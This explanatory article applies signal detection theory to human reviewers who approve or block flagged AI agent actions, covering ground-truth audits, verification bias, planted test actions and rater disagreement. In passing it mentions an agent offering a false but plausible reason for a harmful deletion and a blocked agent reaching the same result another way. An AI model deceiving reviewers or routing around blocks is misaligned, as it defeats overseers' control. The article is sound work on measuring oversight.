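# Measuring how well human reviewers of flagged AI agent actions tell harmful from harmless, and how ready they are to block

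## What a reviewer of flagged agent actions decides, and the two quantities to measure

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some of these actions can't be undone, so developers often have a person review the risky ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes the usual arrangement as an approval gate, in which software classifies each proposed action and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. The gate's protection is limited by the quality of that person's decisions, which can be poor for two reasons. The reviewer may be unable to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, or may tell them apart well enough but approve or block too readily.

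Psychologists and engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to assess observers who must decide on uncertain evidence. It provides a separate measure for each failing. Sensitivity, written d', is how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones. The criterion, written c, is how dangerous an action must seem before the reviewer blocks it.

### From proposed action to decision

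Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks a person to approve certain actions, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). According to Anthropic's documentation, users can write rules for these commands. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command without involving a person. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Some commands bring up a prompt even when an allow rule matches, such as those that delete a critical path. Here, the flagger means rules of this kind, or a model that does the same job, and a flagged action is one that the flagger holds for a person.

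Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a failing test suite, and the agent proposes `rm -rf data/tmp`, which deletes a folder. The command matches an ask rule, so a prompt appears. The deletion is harmless if the folder holds files that the tests will regenerate, but harmful if a colleague left the only copy of last week's results there. The command is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to judge from the agent's stated reason, the contents of the folder (if the reviewer looks), and whatever the reviewer knows about the project.

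The command runs if the reviewer approves it, while blocking it saves the folder but may not stop the agent. According to Anthropic, when a person answers "No" with a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason for the denial and the model continues working; a "No" without a comment stops the turn in the main conversation. If the agent then proposes a different deletion and the flagger holds that one too, it counts as a new flagged action with its own decision.

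Approving or blocking actions is only part of how people oversee agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the interviewers' own company, and found at least four forms of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the results afterwards. Deciding whether to approve or block a flagged action fits best under real-time monitoring. A reviewer's d' and c don't measure how well planning prevents dangerous commands or how well later review catches them.

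### The four outcomes

Every flagged action is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either blocks or approves it. That makes four outcomes.

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | hit | miss |
| **Harmless action** | false block | correct approval |

The hit rate H is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks. The false-block rate F is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, an error called a false alarm in signal detection theory. A false block is the reviewer's error, not the flagger's, because the flagger may have had good reason to hold a harmless action and the reviewer's job was to let it through. Measuring either rate requires knowing which actions were harmful, which is often difficult to establish. The reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed with each other only moderately.

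H means little without F. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes, I saw it" every time. This perfect score is equally compatible with an excellent memory and with total amnesia plus a habit of answering "yes". Similarly, a reviewer who is tested only on harmful actions and blocks them all could be good at recognizing harm or could just block everything, so the test has to include harmless actions as well.

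The table also treats harmful actions as the signal and blocking as the "yes" response. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention in a study of language models that audit other models' recommendations, where rejecting a flawed recommendation counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from an AI system, uses the opposite convention. Its signal is correct advice and its "yes" response is accepting that advice, so a negative criterion (c) describes someone inclined to accept. Switching conventions leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A reviewer who approves nearly everything has a positive c under the blocking convention and a negative c under the accepting one, so comparing published values of c requires checking which convention each paper uses.

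### The model behind the two numbers

The model uses a single number to represent how dangerous a flagged action seems to the reviewer, with higher numbers for more alarming actions. The number varies between actions, since a harmless deletion can involve a folder with an ominous name and a harmful one can look like routine cleanup. It can also vary when the same reviewer sees the same action again, because the reviewer may notice a detail on one occasion and miss it on another.

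The model assumes that the impressions produced by harmless actions follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve, and that those produced by harmful actions follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred further towards danger. If zero is the centre of the harmless curve and the unit is the standard deviation of either curve, the centre of the harmful curve lies at d'. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing; when it is 4, they barely overlap. This version is called the equal-variance model because it assumes the curves are equally wide. If the real curves differ in width, the computed d' can change as the criterion moves.

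The reviewer then blocks any action whose apparent danger exceeds a cut-off, k, and approves the rest. H is the part of the harmful curve above k, and F is the part of the harmless curve above k. Because the curves overlap, no value of k blocks every harmful action and approves every harmless one. Raising k lowers both H and F. A reviewer's ROC curve is the set of (F, H) pairs produced by changing only k.

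Nobody can observe k or the two curves, but H and F can be calculated from the log, and the z-transform converts those rates to positions on the danger scale. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The function is NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet and qnorm in the statistics language R.

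Since a share F of the harmless curve lies above k, and that curve is centred on zero, z(F) = −k. The harmful curve is centred on d', so z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes k:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

For the criterion, the convention is to measure the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves, which lies at d'/2:

c = k − d'/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c puts the cut-off on the dangerous side of the midpoint, so the reviewer is reluctant to block. A negative c means that slight suspicion is enough for the reviewer to block. At c = 0, the reviewer misses harmful actions and blocks harmless ones at the same rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses both formulas in this form. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prints the formula for c without its minus sign, which would label reluctant reviewers as eager to block. Its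 own example of a person who says "yes" too easily, at c = −1, requires the minus sign.

In signal detection theory, a reviewer errs because an action seemed safer or more dangerous than it was. This assumes that the reviewer looked at the action. An approval given without reading the prompt is a lapse, which the two curves do not describe.

### Three reviewers

Take three invented reviewers who each decide on the same 1,000 flagged actions, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless.

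| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 60 | 54 | 906 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0 | 82 | 165 | 817 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 60 | 180 | 780 |

For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.06) is −1.55. The difference gives d' of about 1.81, and minus half the sum gives c of about 0.65. B has the same d' with the cut-off exactly at the midpoint, which yields a hit rate of about 0.82 and a false-block rate of about 0.18. (The counts for B come from the unrounded rates.)

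A is more accurate, with 906 correct decisions to B's 817, but A tells harmful from harmless no better than B does. A approves more, and when nine actions in ten are harmless, approving is usually right. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 actions without reading them would get 900 right, more than B, but would stop none of the harmful ones. If 500 of the actions were harmful and 500 harmless, B would still get 817 right, while A would get only 770. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, sets percent correct aside because it depends on how common the signal is as well as on the observer.

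Accuracy is still a poor measure of ability when the two kinds of item are equally common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One scores 84% and the other 74%, but they are about equally able to tell old faces from new, with a d' of about 2 each. The second person scores lower because they say "old" far too often.

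B stops 22 more harmful actions than A but holds up 111 more harmless ones, so which of them an employer should prefer depends on how serious each kind of error is. The choice is about where to set the cut-off for blocking, which a reviewer can move without learning anything new. McClelland notes that experiments have repeatedly shown people shifting their cut-offs when the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms changes. He suspects that naval commanders do the same. In 1987 the USS Stark failed to detect two incoming Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The next year the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 civilians aboard. The link between the two events is his conjecture, but it illustrates how one notorious error could shift a cut-off without any change in what the observer can see.

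A and C would look identical in an incident log, because each lets 40 harmful actions through. But C blocks 180 harmless actions and A only 54, and C can't close that gap by blocking less readily without also letting more harmful actions through. C would have to block about 42% of the harmless actions, some 380 of the 900, to catch as many harmful ones as B by blocking more readily. Asking C to be stricter only moves C along an ROC curve that is worse than A's. Better information about each action, or training in how to read it, might raise d'.

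### From radar screens to AI oversight

The theory grew out of the military problem of detecting aircraft by radar. McClelland traces it to a 1954 paper by Wilson Tanner and John Swets on research funded by the US Army Signal Corps. He takes his account of the ROC curve from David Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. By the early 1970s, radiologists had begun to use the theory to assess how well people read medical images.

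Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight is effective only if it reliably reduces risk, and that reliably detecting errors is crucial to that. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. They split detection into sensitivity and response bias (the tendency to report an error, given how strong the evidence of one appears), and give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect either. Somebody must choose a standard of fairness before a reviewer can detect unfairness. Reviewers of flagged agent actions likewise need a standard of harm to judge whether an action such as a deletion is harmful.

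The article proposes a framework and reports no measurements, so it leaves open how sensitive overseers are, where their criteria lie, and how much any of the listed features changes either quantity.

Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say "yes" than people who worked alone. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this difference. Each participant judged only ten puzzles in the test phase, too few to say much about any individual. "Yes" meant that a theme was present, so the result does not show whether AI recommendations would make reviewers more or less ready to block.

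Chen and colleagues used a task closer to the approval gate, but their five overseers were language models, not people. Each accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, while the experimenters varied how elaborately the recommending system claimed to have checked its work. The overseers caught almost every error throughout. The most susceptible overseer's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the claims grew more detailed, which the paper treats as a shift of criterion. However, a hit rate near the ceiling is weak evidence that sensitivity held steady. If the hit rate were 0.99 at both ends, d' would fall from about 2.1 to 0.6 and c would also fall, though this calculation is not in the paper.

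Neither experiment had a human reviewer judge an agent's proposed actions. Even precise estimates of d' and c for such a reviewer would not fully measure effectiveness, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define as how far oversight reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Both quantities count the loss of a production database as one miss, the same as the loss of a scratch file. They also cover only the reviewer's decision, so a block counts as a hit even if the agent reaches the same result by another route. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a type of trial that could provide some of the missing evidence. Overseers monitor a system for a set period while testers record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. The paper warns that such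 trials need considerable money and expertise, and that results from one setting may not transfer to another.

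## Finding out which flagged actions were harmful

An approval gate's log normally records what the reviewer decided but not which actions were harmful, so H and F can't be calculated from the log alone. A blocked action never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done, and harm from an approved action may surface months later or never. For example, suppose the reviewer approves `rm -rf data/tmp` and the folder held the only copy of a colleague's results from last week. The colleague may not look for them until the end of the quarter, and may then blame a disk fault.

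The approval rate can't replace knowing which flagged actions were harmful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flagged actions are harmful and the reviewer approves 900. The reviewer may have blocked all 100 harmful actions and no others, which gives H = 1 and F = 0. Or the reviewer may have blocked 100 at random, 10 harmful and 90 harmless, which makes H and F both 0.10 and d' zero. If π is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, the blocked share equals πH + (1 − π)F, which is one equation with three unknowns. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents involving AI agents, also warns that a high approval rate alone doesn't demonstrate informed oversight.

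Review times are more useful, because they can expose lapses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists approval times, edit rates and rejection rates as signs of whether a person is really reviewing. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the paper would class the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to them. An approval that arrives half a second after a long command appears is probably a lapse. But a quick approval can also come from someone who has checked the same command fifty times, and a slow one from someone who left the prompt open and walked away. Knowing exactly who read what would still not show which actions were harmful.

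### Expert re-review of a random sample

The most direct remedy is to have experts judge a random sample of the flagged actions again, with more time and information than the reviewer had. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing this with past cases and comparing what the experts find with what overseers catch under a normal workload. For the deletion, an expert would list the folder's contents, look for a backup and ask the owner. This only works if the system saved a record of the folder when the flagger held the action, since the agent or a colleague may have changed the folder afterwards.

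The experts shouldn't know what the reviewer decided. They also shouldn't look at the live system, where an empty folder, for example, could reveal that the reviewer approved a deletion. Nor should they hear about any later incident, which would make the danger seem more obvious than it was at the time.

The main resource this method needs is expert time, about 63 hours for 190 re-reviews at 20 minutes each. The method also fails when experts share the reviewer's blind spots. If the agent gives a false but plausible reason for a deletion and both the reviewer and the expert believe it, the audit records a miss as a correct approval and H comes out too high. Experts can prevent this by inspecting the folder, since a second opinion based on the same prompt does little to help.

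### Auditing every block but only some approvals

Organizations short of expert time may well check every block, because blocks are few and developers complain about them, but only a fraction of the approvals. For example, if a reviewer blocks 100 of 1,000 flagged actions and approves the other 900, experts might audit all 100 blocks and a random sample of 90 approvals.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
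|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, all audited | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Approved and audited | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| All approved, estimated | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Each audited approval stands for ten approvals, so the 4 harmful ones represent about 40 and the 86 harmless ones about 860. H is 60/100, or 0.60, and F is 40/900, or 0.044. These rates give a d' of about 1.96 and a c of about +0.72. The positive c indicates that the reviewer is reluctant to block.

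Using only the audited cases, without weights, gives H = 60/64, or 0.94, and F = 40/126, or 0.32. From these, d' is about 2.0, almost unchanged, but c is about −0.53. This makes the reviewer look too eager to block, and a manager might respond by asking them to approve more actions, even though they already let 40 harmful ones through.

The estimate of sensitivity is still correct without the weights because they cancel out of the odds ratio. In the full queue, the odds that the reviewer blocks a harmful action are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the odds for a harmless action are 40 to 860, or about 0.047. The odds ratio is therefore 32.25. In the audited cases, the odds are 60 to 4 and 40 to 86. Both are ten times too high because the audit included only a tenth of the approvals in each group, so their ratio is still 32.25.

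If the two bell curves were logistic, a shape close to the normal but with heavier tails, the distance between them would be exactly the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, and uneven auditing would not change it. With normal curves this is only approximately true, so d' moves slightly. The criterion, c, depends on the sum of the two transformed rates, and uneven auditing inflates both, so their combined inflation lowers c. In the logistic version, c falls by exactly the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two audit rates, here ln 10. An organization that no longer knows how many approvals it audited can therefore still estimate d' roughly, but not c.

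Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises because doctors usually perform the definitive test only on patients whose first test looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to have the disease; of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have the disease. Judged only by the biopsied patients, the scan appears to detect 91% of disease and correctly clear 58% of healthy patients. Weighting the results by Begg and Greenes's method changes these figures to 57% and 91%. Cronin and Vickers don't calculate d' or c, but their figures imply a d' of about 1.5 both before and after weighting, while c rises from about −0.56 to +0.59.

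The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who had the biopsy. For a reviewer's decisions, this means that auditors choose at random which approvals to check. If they check approvals that drew complaints, harmful actions will be over-represented, and multiplying by ten will greatly overstate the number of misses. Auditors can check some kinds of approval more heavily, as long as they choose at random within each kind and record the rates. For example, they could audit half of the approved deletions and a twentieth of all other approvals, and give those cases weights of 2 and 20.

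Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise because it is based on only four misses. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 90 is about 1.2% to 11.0%, or 11 to 99 harmful actions among the 900 approvals.

| Harmful share of approvals | Harmful approvals | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (lower limit) | 11 | 0.85 | 0.043 | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| 4.4% (observed) | 40 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 1.96 | 0.72 |
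| 11.0% (upper limit) | 99 | 0.38 | 0.048 | 1.4 | 0.99 |

F barely changes across the rows because nearly all approvals are harmless in each one, but the reviewer could be catching most of the harmful actions or barely a third of them. Doubling the audit to 180 approvals and finding 8 harmful ones would narrow the range for H to roughly 0.44 to 0.77.

Cronin and Vickers also found that a few cases can greatly change the corrected estimate. When they changed the number of diseased patients from 5 to 0 among the 40 biopsied after a normal scan, the corrected detection rate rose from 57% to 100%. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and the 95% confidence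 intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. An audit that finds no misses is especially misleading, because the correction then gives a hit rate of 100% however few approvals the auditors checked.

### Following up what happened

Waiting to see which approved actions cause trouble takes less work than re-review and can reveal harm that an expert wouldn't predict. It can't cover blocked actions, although testers can run some of those in a disposable copy of the system. An organization that sends blocks to experts but relies on incident reports for approvals judges the two groups by different standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification, and warns that using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes the method under study look better than it is. In one trial of lung scans, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or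 near-normal scans had an angiogram, the definitive test for a clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up, which showed no sign of a clot.

In the example of 1,000 flagged actions, suppose only 10 of the 40 harmful actions the reviewer approved lead to a recorded incident. The other 30 count as harmless, so H rises from 0.60 to 0.86, d' rises from 1.96 to about 2.8, and c falls from 0.72 to 0.32. The reviewer seems much better at telling harmful from harmless actions, and less reluctant to block, because most of the misses were never recorded. A longer follow-up period helps, but it delays the result and makes it harder to trace a loss to one action among thousands.

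Outcomes also depend on luck. If a nightly backup happened to include the deleted folder, the action did no lasting damage, but the reviewer who approved it may not have known about the backup. The organization has to decide in advance whether "harmful" means that damage occurred or was likely given the facts at the time. Judging by the facts at the time is fairer, since the reviewer must decide before anything happens. Incident reports are still a useful check on the experts, because an incident traced to an approved action they had labelled harmless suggests that they overlooked something.

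### Planting actions of known status

A planted action is a test action that the tester puts into the reviewer's queue and that can never run. The tester wrote it, so they know from the start whether it is harmful. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, that testers have already hidden failures in records of agent activity to see what automated monitors miss. According to the report, as of November 2026 nobody had run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

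One proposal is to plant flaws throughout an AI company's agent activity and count those that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers identify. This measures the monitors and reviewers together, since a flaw that the monitors let through counts as missed even though no reviewer saw it. To measure the reviewers alone, testers have to put planted actions straight into the review queue, or count only those that the monitors held for review.

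Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Threat image projection software, or TIP, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners get a message when they find or miss a projected image, and when they raise an alarm but no image was projected.

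Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose threat image projection (TIP) hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. TIP results can therefore help tell stronger screeners from weaker ones, given enough images per screener (about 100 for a rough comparison).

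The absolute hit rate is less reliable. Screeners found projected threats more often than real ones, which they caught in 79% of covert tests, so a screener who spots 90% of projected threats will probably spot fewer than 90% of real ones. Tests with planted agent actions could overstate reviewers' hit rates in the same way if testers write harmful commands that are more obvious than the ones agents propose.

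#### Harmless controls

Buser and colleagues could not calculate d' or c because they had no false-alarm rate. The TIP system gave only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. They suggest adding prepared images of whole bags, some without a threat. In other work on X-ray screening, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using d' and a related measure, A', rather than the hit rate alone.

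The tester can write each harmful agent action along with a harmless version that differs only in the fact that creates the danger. In both versions, the agent might propose `rm -rf data/tmp` and give the same reason, but the folder would hold irreplaceable files in the harmful version and replaceable ones in the harmless version. The tester should give the files different names in each version and show the two versions weeks apart or to different reviewers.

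Matching protects the measurement when reviewers notice that something is a test. Suppose every planted action has an unusually tidy explanation, and a reviewer learns to block anything that has one. H will be close to 1, but if half the planted actions are harmless twins with equally tidy explanations, F will be close to 1 too, and d' will stay near zero. Taking F from audited real actions would save the work of writing twins, but it would hide the reviewer's reliance on tidiness, because real actions lack these unusually tidy explanations.

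When a test pairs harmful tasks with benign versions, the labels on both need checking. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents operating a computer will carry out harmful requests, uses such pairs. *SEAM* gave a language model the pages from both versions, shuffled and unlabeled, and asked whether carrying out the request would put someone at risk. The model agreed with the intended label in 2,221 of 2,400 verdicts. Most of the disagreements were harmful versions that it judged safe, as expected in a benchmark built around hidden danger, but it also judged the benign version harmful 30 times. If a benign version used to test reviewers were actually dangerous, a correct block would count as a false block.

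#### Realism and recognition

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images where the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had added the threat to a bag. The surroundings therefore mattered as well as the threat, and a planted command likewise needs a believable task, a plausible history of earlier steps and files that the reviewer can open. Changing one fact in a complete prompt from a past session should produce fewer oddities than inserting an invented command into whatever the agent is doing.

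Reviewers can also learn to recognize individual plants. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average TIP hit rate rose over the four years, and they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate nears 90%, because the test then does little to distinguish between screeners.

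Cues outside the content of a planted action may also give it away, such as an odd account name or a prompt that arrives when no agent is running. Testers can check for these cues by showing reviewers a mix of old planted and real actions and asking which were tests. Reviewers who know that tests are running may be more careful than usual, even if they don't recognize any particular plant. Pistillo and colleagues say this plausibly makes such tests overstate how well reviewers detect harmful actions in ordinary work.

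#### A guarantee that the action cannot run

Reviewers will approve some of the planted harmful commands, so the test has to be safe when they do. Hsu and colleagues describe periodically injecting incorrect actions and intercepting them. Never sending the planted command to the agent's tools is safer still. The test program writes a prompt to the reviewer's queue and records the answer, and it has no connection to the software that runs commands. The command should also refer only to decoy files and accounts, in case somebody copies it into a terminal.

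Testers should approve every planted action themselves in a trial run and confirm that nothing happens. They should also disable each safeguard deliberately to check that the others still work. *SEAM* includes 50 tests of its own checks based on this principle, each of which introduces a fault and passes only if the check catches it. Testers must also contain the effects of a block. The agent must not receive a refusal for something it never proposed, and somebody must be available to call off the alarm if a reviewer warns a colleague that an agent is about to delete the colleague's data.

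#### The effect on the harmful share

Planting harmful actions raises the harmful share of the queue, which can change how reviewers behave. If 100 of 1,000 real actions are harmful, adding 50 harmful plants raises the share from 10% to about 14%, and adding a harmless twin for each lowers it only slightly. Keeping it at 10% would take 450 harmless plants alongside the 50 harmful ones, which would increase the reviewer's work by half.

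*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether adding many images that always contain a target, known as catch trials, could help people find rare tumours. The participants, mostly students with no training in reading mammograms, searched computer images for letters in one experiment and for fuzzy discs resembling tumours in another. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them. The study compared this method with double screening, in which two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements.

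With the fuzzy discs, catch trials raised the hit rate and almost tripled the false-alarm rate, while d' stayed about the same and the criterion shifted towards reporting a target. With the letters, participants given catch trials spent an average of 22.8 seconds before declaring that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening, but the evidence of a higher d' was weak. This is another reason not to treat longer review times as a sign of better judgement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of catch trials on an individual, because the two procedures also used different numbers of people and different rules for combining their answers.

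Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, changed fewer things at once. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. In one condition, they also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. Either all of these contained a T and were scattered through the task, or half contained a T and all 50 were grouped in the middle. Both versions helped students find more of the T's in the ordinary displays, with no detectable rise in false alarms, which the researchers interpret as a gain in sensitivity. A second experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

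The two studies disagree about which quantity changes, perhaps because a T is easier to distinguish from its background than a fuzzy disc. Either result is a problem for testers who plant actions only to measure reviewers. Reviewers who see many planted deletions may become better at spotting dangerous deletions, or readier to block them, without changing how they handle leaked passwords. A test made up mainly of deletions would then overstate how well they catch harm in general. Testers can limit this distortion by planting actions rarely and at a constant rate, and by including different kinds of harm in roughly the proportions found in audits. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed to project threats onto 2.9% of bags.

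### When experts disagree about harm

All three methods need someone to decide what counts as harmful, and competent people may disagree. One engineer may think deleting a colleague's temporary results is harmful, while another may think the colleague should have saved them elsewhere.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* reports how much raters agreed about 125 agent actions, but the raters were three personas played by a language model, so the figure doesn't measure human disagreement. The personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, sorted the actions into safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The study deliberately included many hard cases, which probably lowered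 the figure.

The agreement between each pair of personas is more informative than the average. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, but the pragmatic persona agreed less with either of them, at 0.42 and 0.47. It called 87 actions safe, while the cautious persona called 45 safe. Raters evidently apply their own criteria, and two of them can see the same danger but disagree about whether it makes the action unsafe. The majority view of the personas matched the study's reference labels 74% of the time, and those labels were one person's judgements.

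#### What wrong labels do to the results

The audit example had 100 harmful and 900 harmless actions, with H at 0.60 and F at 0.044. Suppose experts label all 1,000 actions but mistakenly call 10% of the harmful ones harmless and 5% of the harmless ones harmful, and these mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's decisions. The group labelled harmful then contains 90 harmful actions and 45 harmless ones. The reviewer blocked 54 of the 90 and 2 of the 45, so the measured hit rate is 56/135, or 0.41. The measured false-block rate rises slightly, to 0.051. These rates give a d' of about 1.4 instead of 1.96, and a c of 0.93 instead of 0.72.

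Only 55 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but a third of the actions labelled harmful are actually harmless, because harmless actions are so common that mislabelling even a small share of them has a large effect. In a partial audit that checks one approval in ten and counts each as ten, a single harmless approval labelled harmful adds ten misses that didn't happen. Experts with limited time should therefore recheck the approvals they labelled harmful first.

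Mistakes that experts share with the reviewer raise the measured d' instead of lowering it. If both believe the same misleading explanation, the experts' label will count the reviewer's wrong decision as correct. Experts can therefore agree closely even when the measured d' is wrong, though low agreement is still a warning that it may be too low.

#### Using several raters

The simplest improvement is to have at least two experts label each audited action independently and then discuss the cases where they differ. They should judge separately what the action would have done and whether that was bad enough to count as harm. If they disagree about what the command does, they should investigate further, and if they disagree about how much damage is acceptable, they should write a rule. Keeping the original labels as well as the agreed ones lets others see how much the discussion changed.

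A majority vote treats a split decision as if it were certain. Suppose 10% of actions are harmful, and each of three raters recognizes 80% of harmful actions but calls 10% of harmless ones harmful. If their mistakes are independent, an action that only two of the three call harmful has about a 61% chance of being harmful, compared with about 98% when all three call it harmful.

A latent-class model makes this calculation without knowing the raters' error rates in advance. It treats the true status of each action as unobserved and gives rater j two unknown rates: aⱼ, the chance of calling a harmful action harmful, and bⱼ, the chance of calling a harmless action harmful. With π for the harmful share, the probability that three raters all say "harmful" is

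π a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − π) b₁b₂b₃

The other patterns have similar formulas, with 1 − aⱼ and 1 − bⱼ wherever a rater says "harmless". Software then finds the values that best reproduce how often each pattern occurred. The reviewer being measured can be one of the raters. Blocking then counts as answering "harmful", and the reviewer's two rates are H and F. If the audit checked different fractions of blocks and approvals, the counts need the same weights as before.

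Two raters are too few, because their answers form four patterns, which give only three independent frequencies, while the model has five unknowns. Three raters give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the rates but not enough to test whether the model fits. The minimum is therefore two experts and the reviewer, and adding a third expert allows some testing of the fit.

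The basic model assumes that every action belongs to one of two classes, that each rater's error rates are the same for all actions within a class, and that raters' mistakes are independent given an action's true class. Raters must also do better than chance, or the model can't identify which class is the harmful one. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If an ominous folder name leads two experts to call a harmless action harmful, the model will tend to treat their agreement as the truth and count the reviewer's correct approval as an error. Three personas played by one language model are also poor choices for raters, because they may share the same misunderstandings.

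A latent-class model also can't determine what should count as harm. If a cautious expert and a pragmatic one apply different standards, its "harmful" class will reflect a mixture that neither expert chose. It is more informative to calculate H, F, d' and c separately under the strict and lenient standards. If the reviewer's d' is similar under both but c differs, the experts' disagreement is mainly about how much danger the organization is willing to accept.

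## Computing sensitivity and criterion from counts, with their uncertainty

Once experts or testers have established which flagged actions were harmful, four counts are enough to estimate d' and c: the number of harmful actions, the number of those the reviewer blocked, and the same two numbers for harmless actions. Suppose a reviewer blocks 12 of 20 harmful actions and 12 of 200 harmless ones. H is 0.60 and F is 0.06, the same as for reviewer A earlier, so d' is again 1.81 and c is 0.65. Blocking two more harmful actions would have raised d' to 2.08, and blocking two fewer would have lowered it to 1.55, so the estimates mean little without an uncertainty interval. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for d', c and related measures, and a spreadsheet can do all the calculations in this example.

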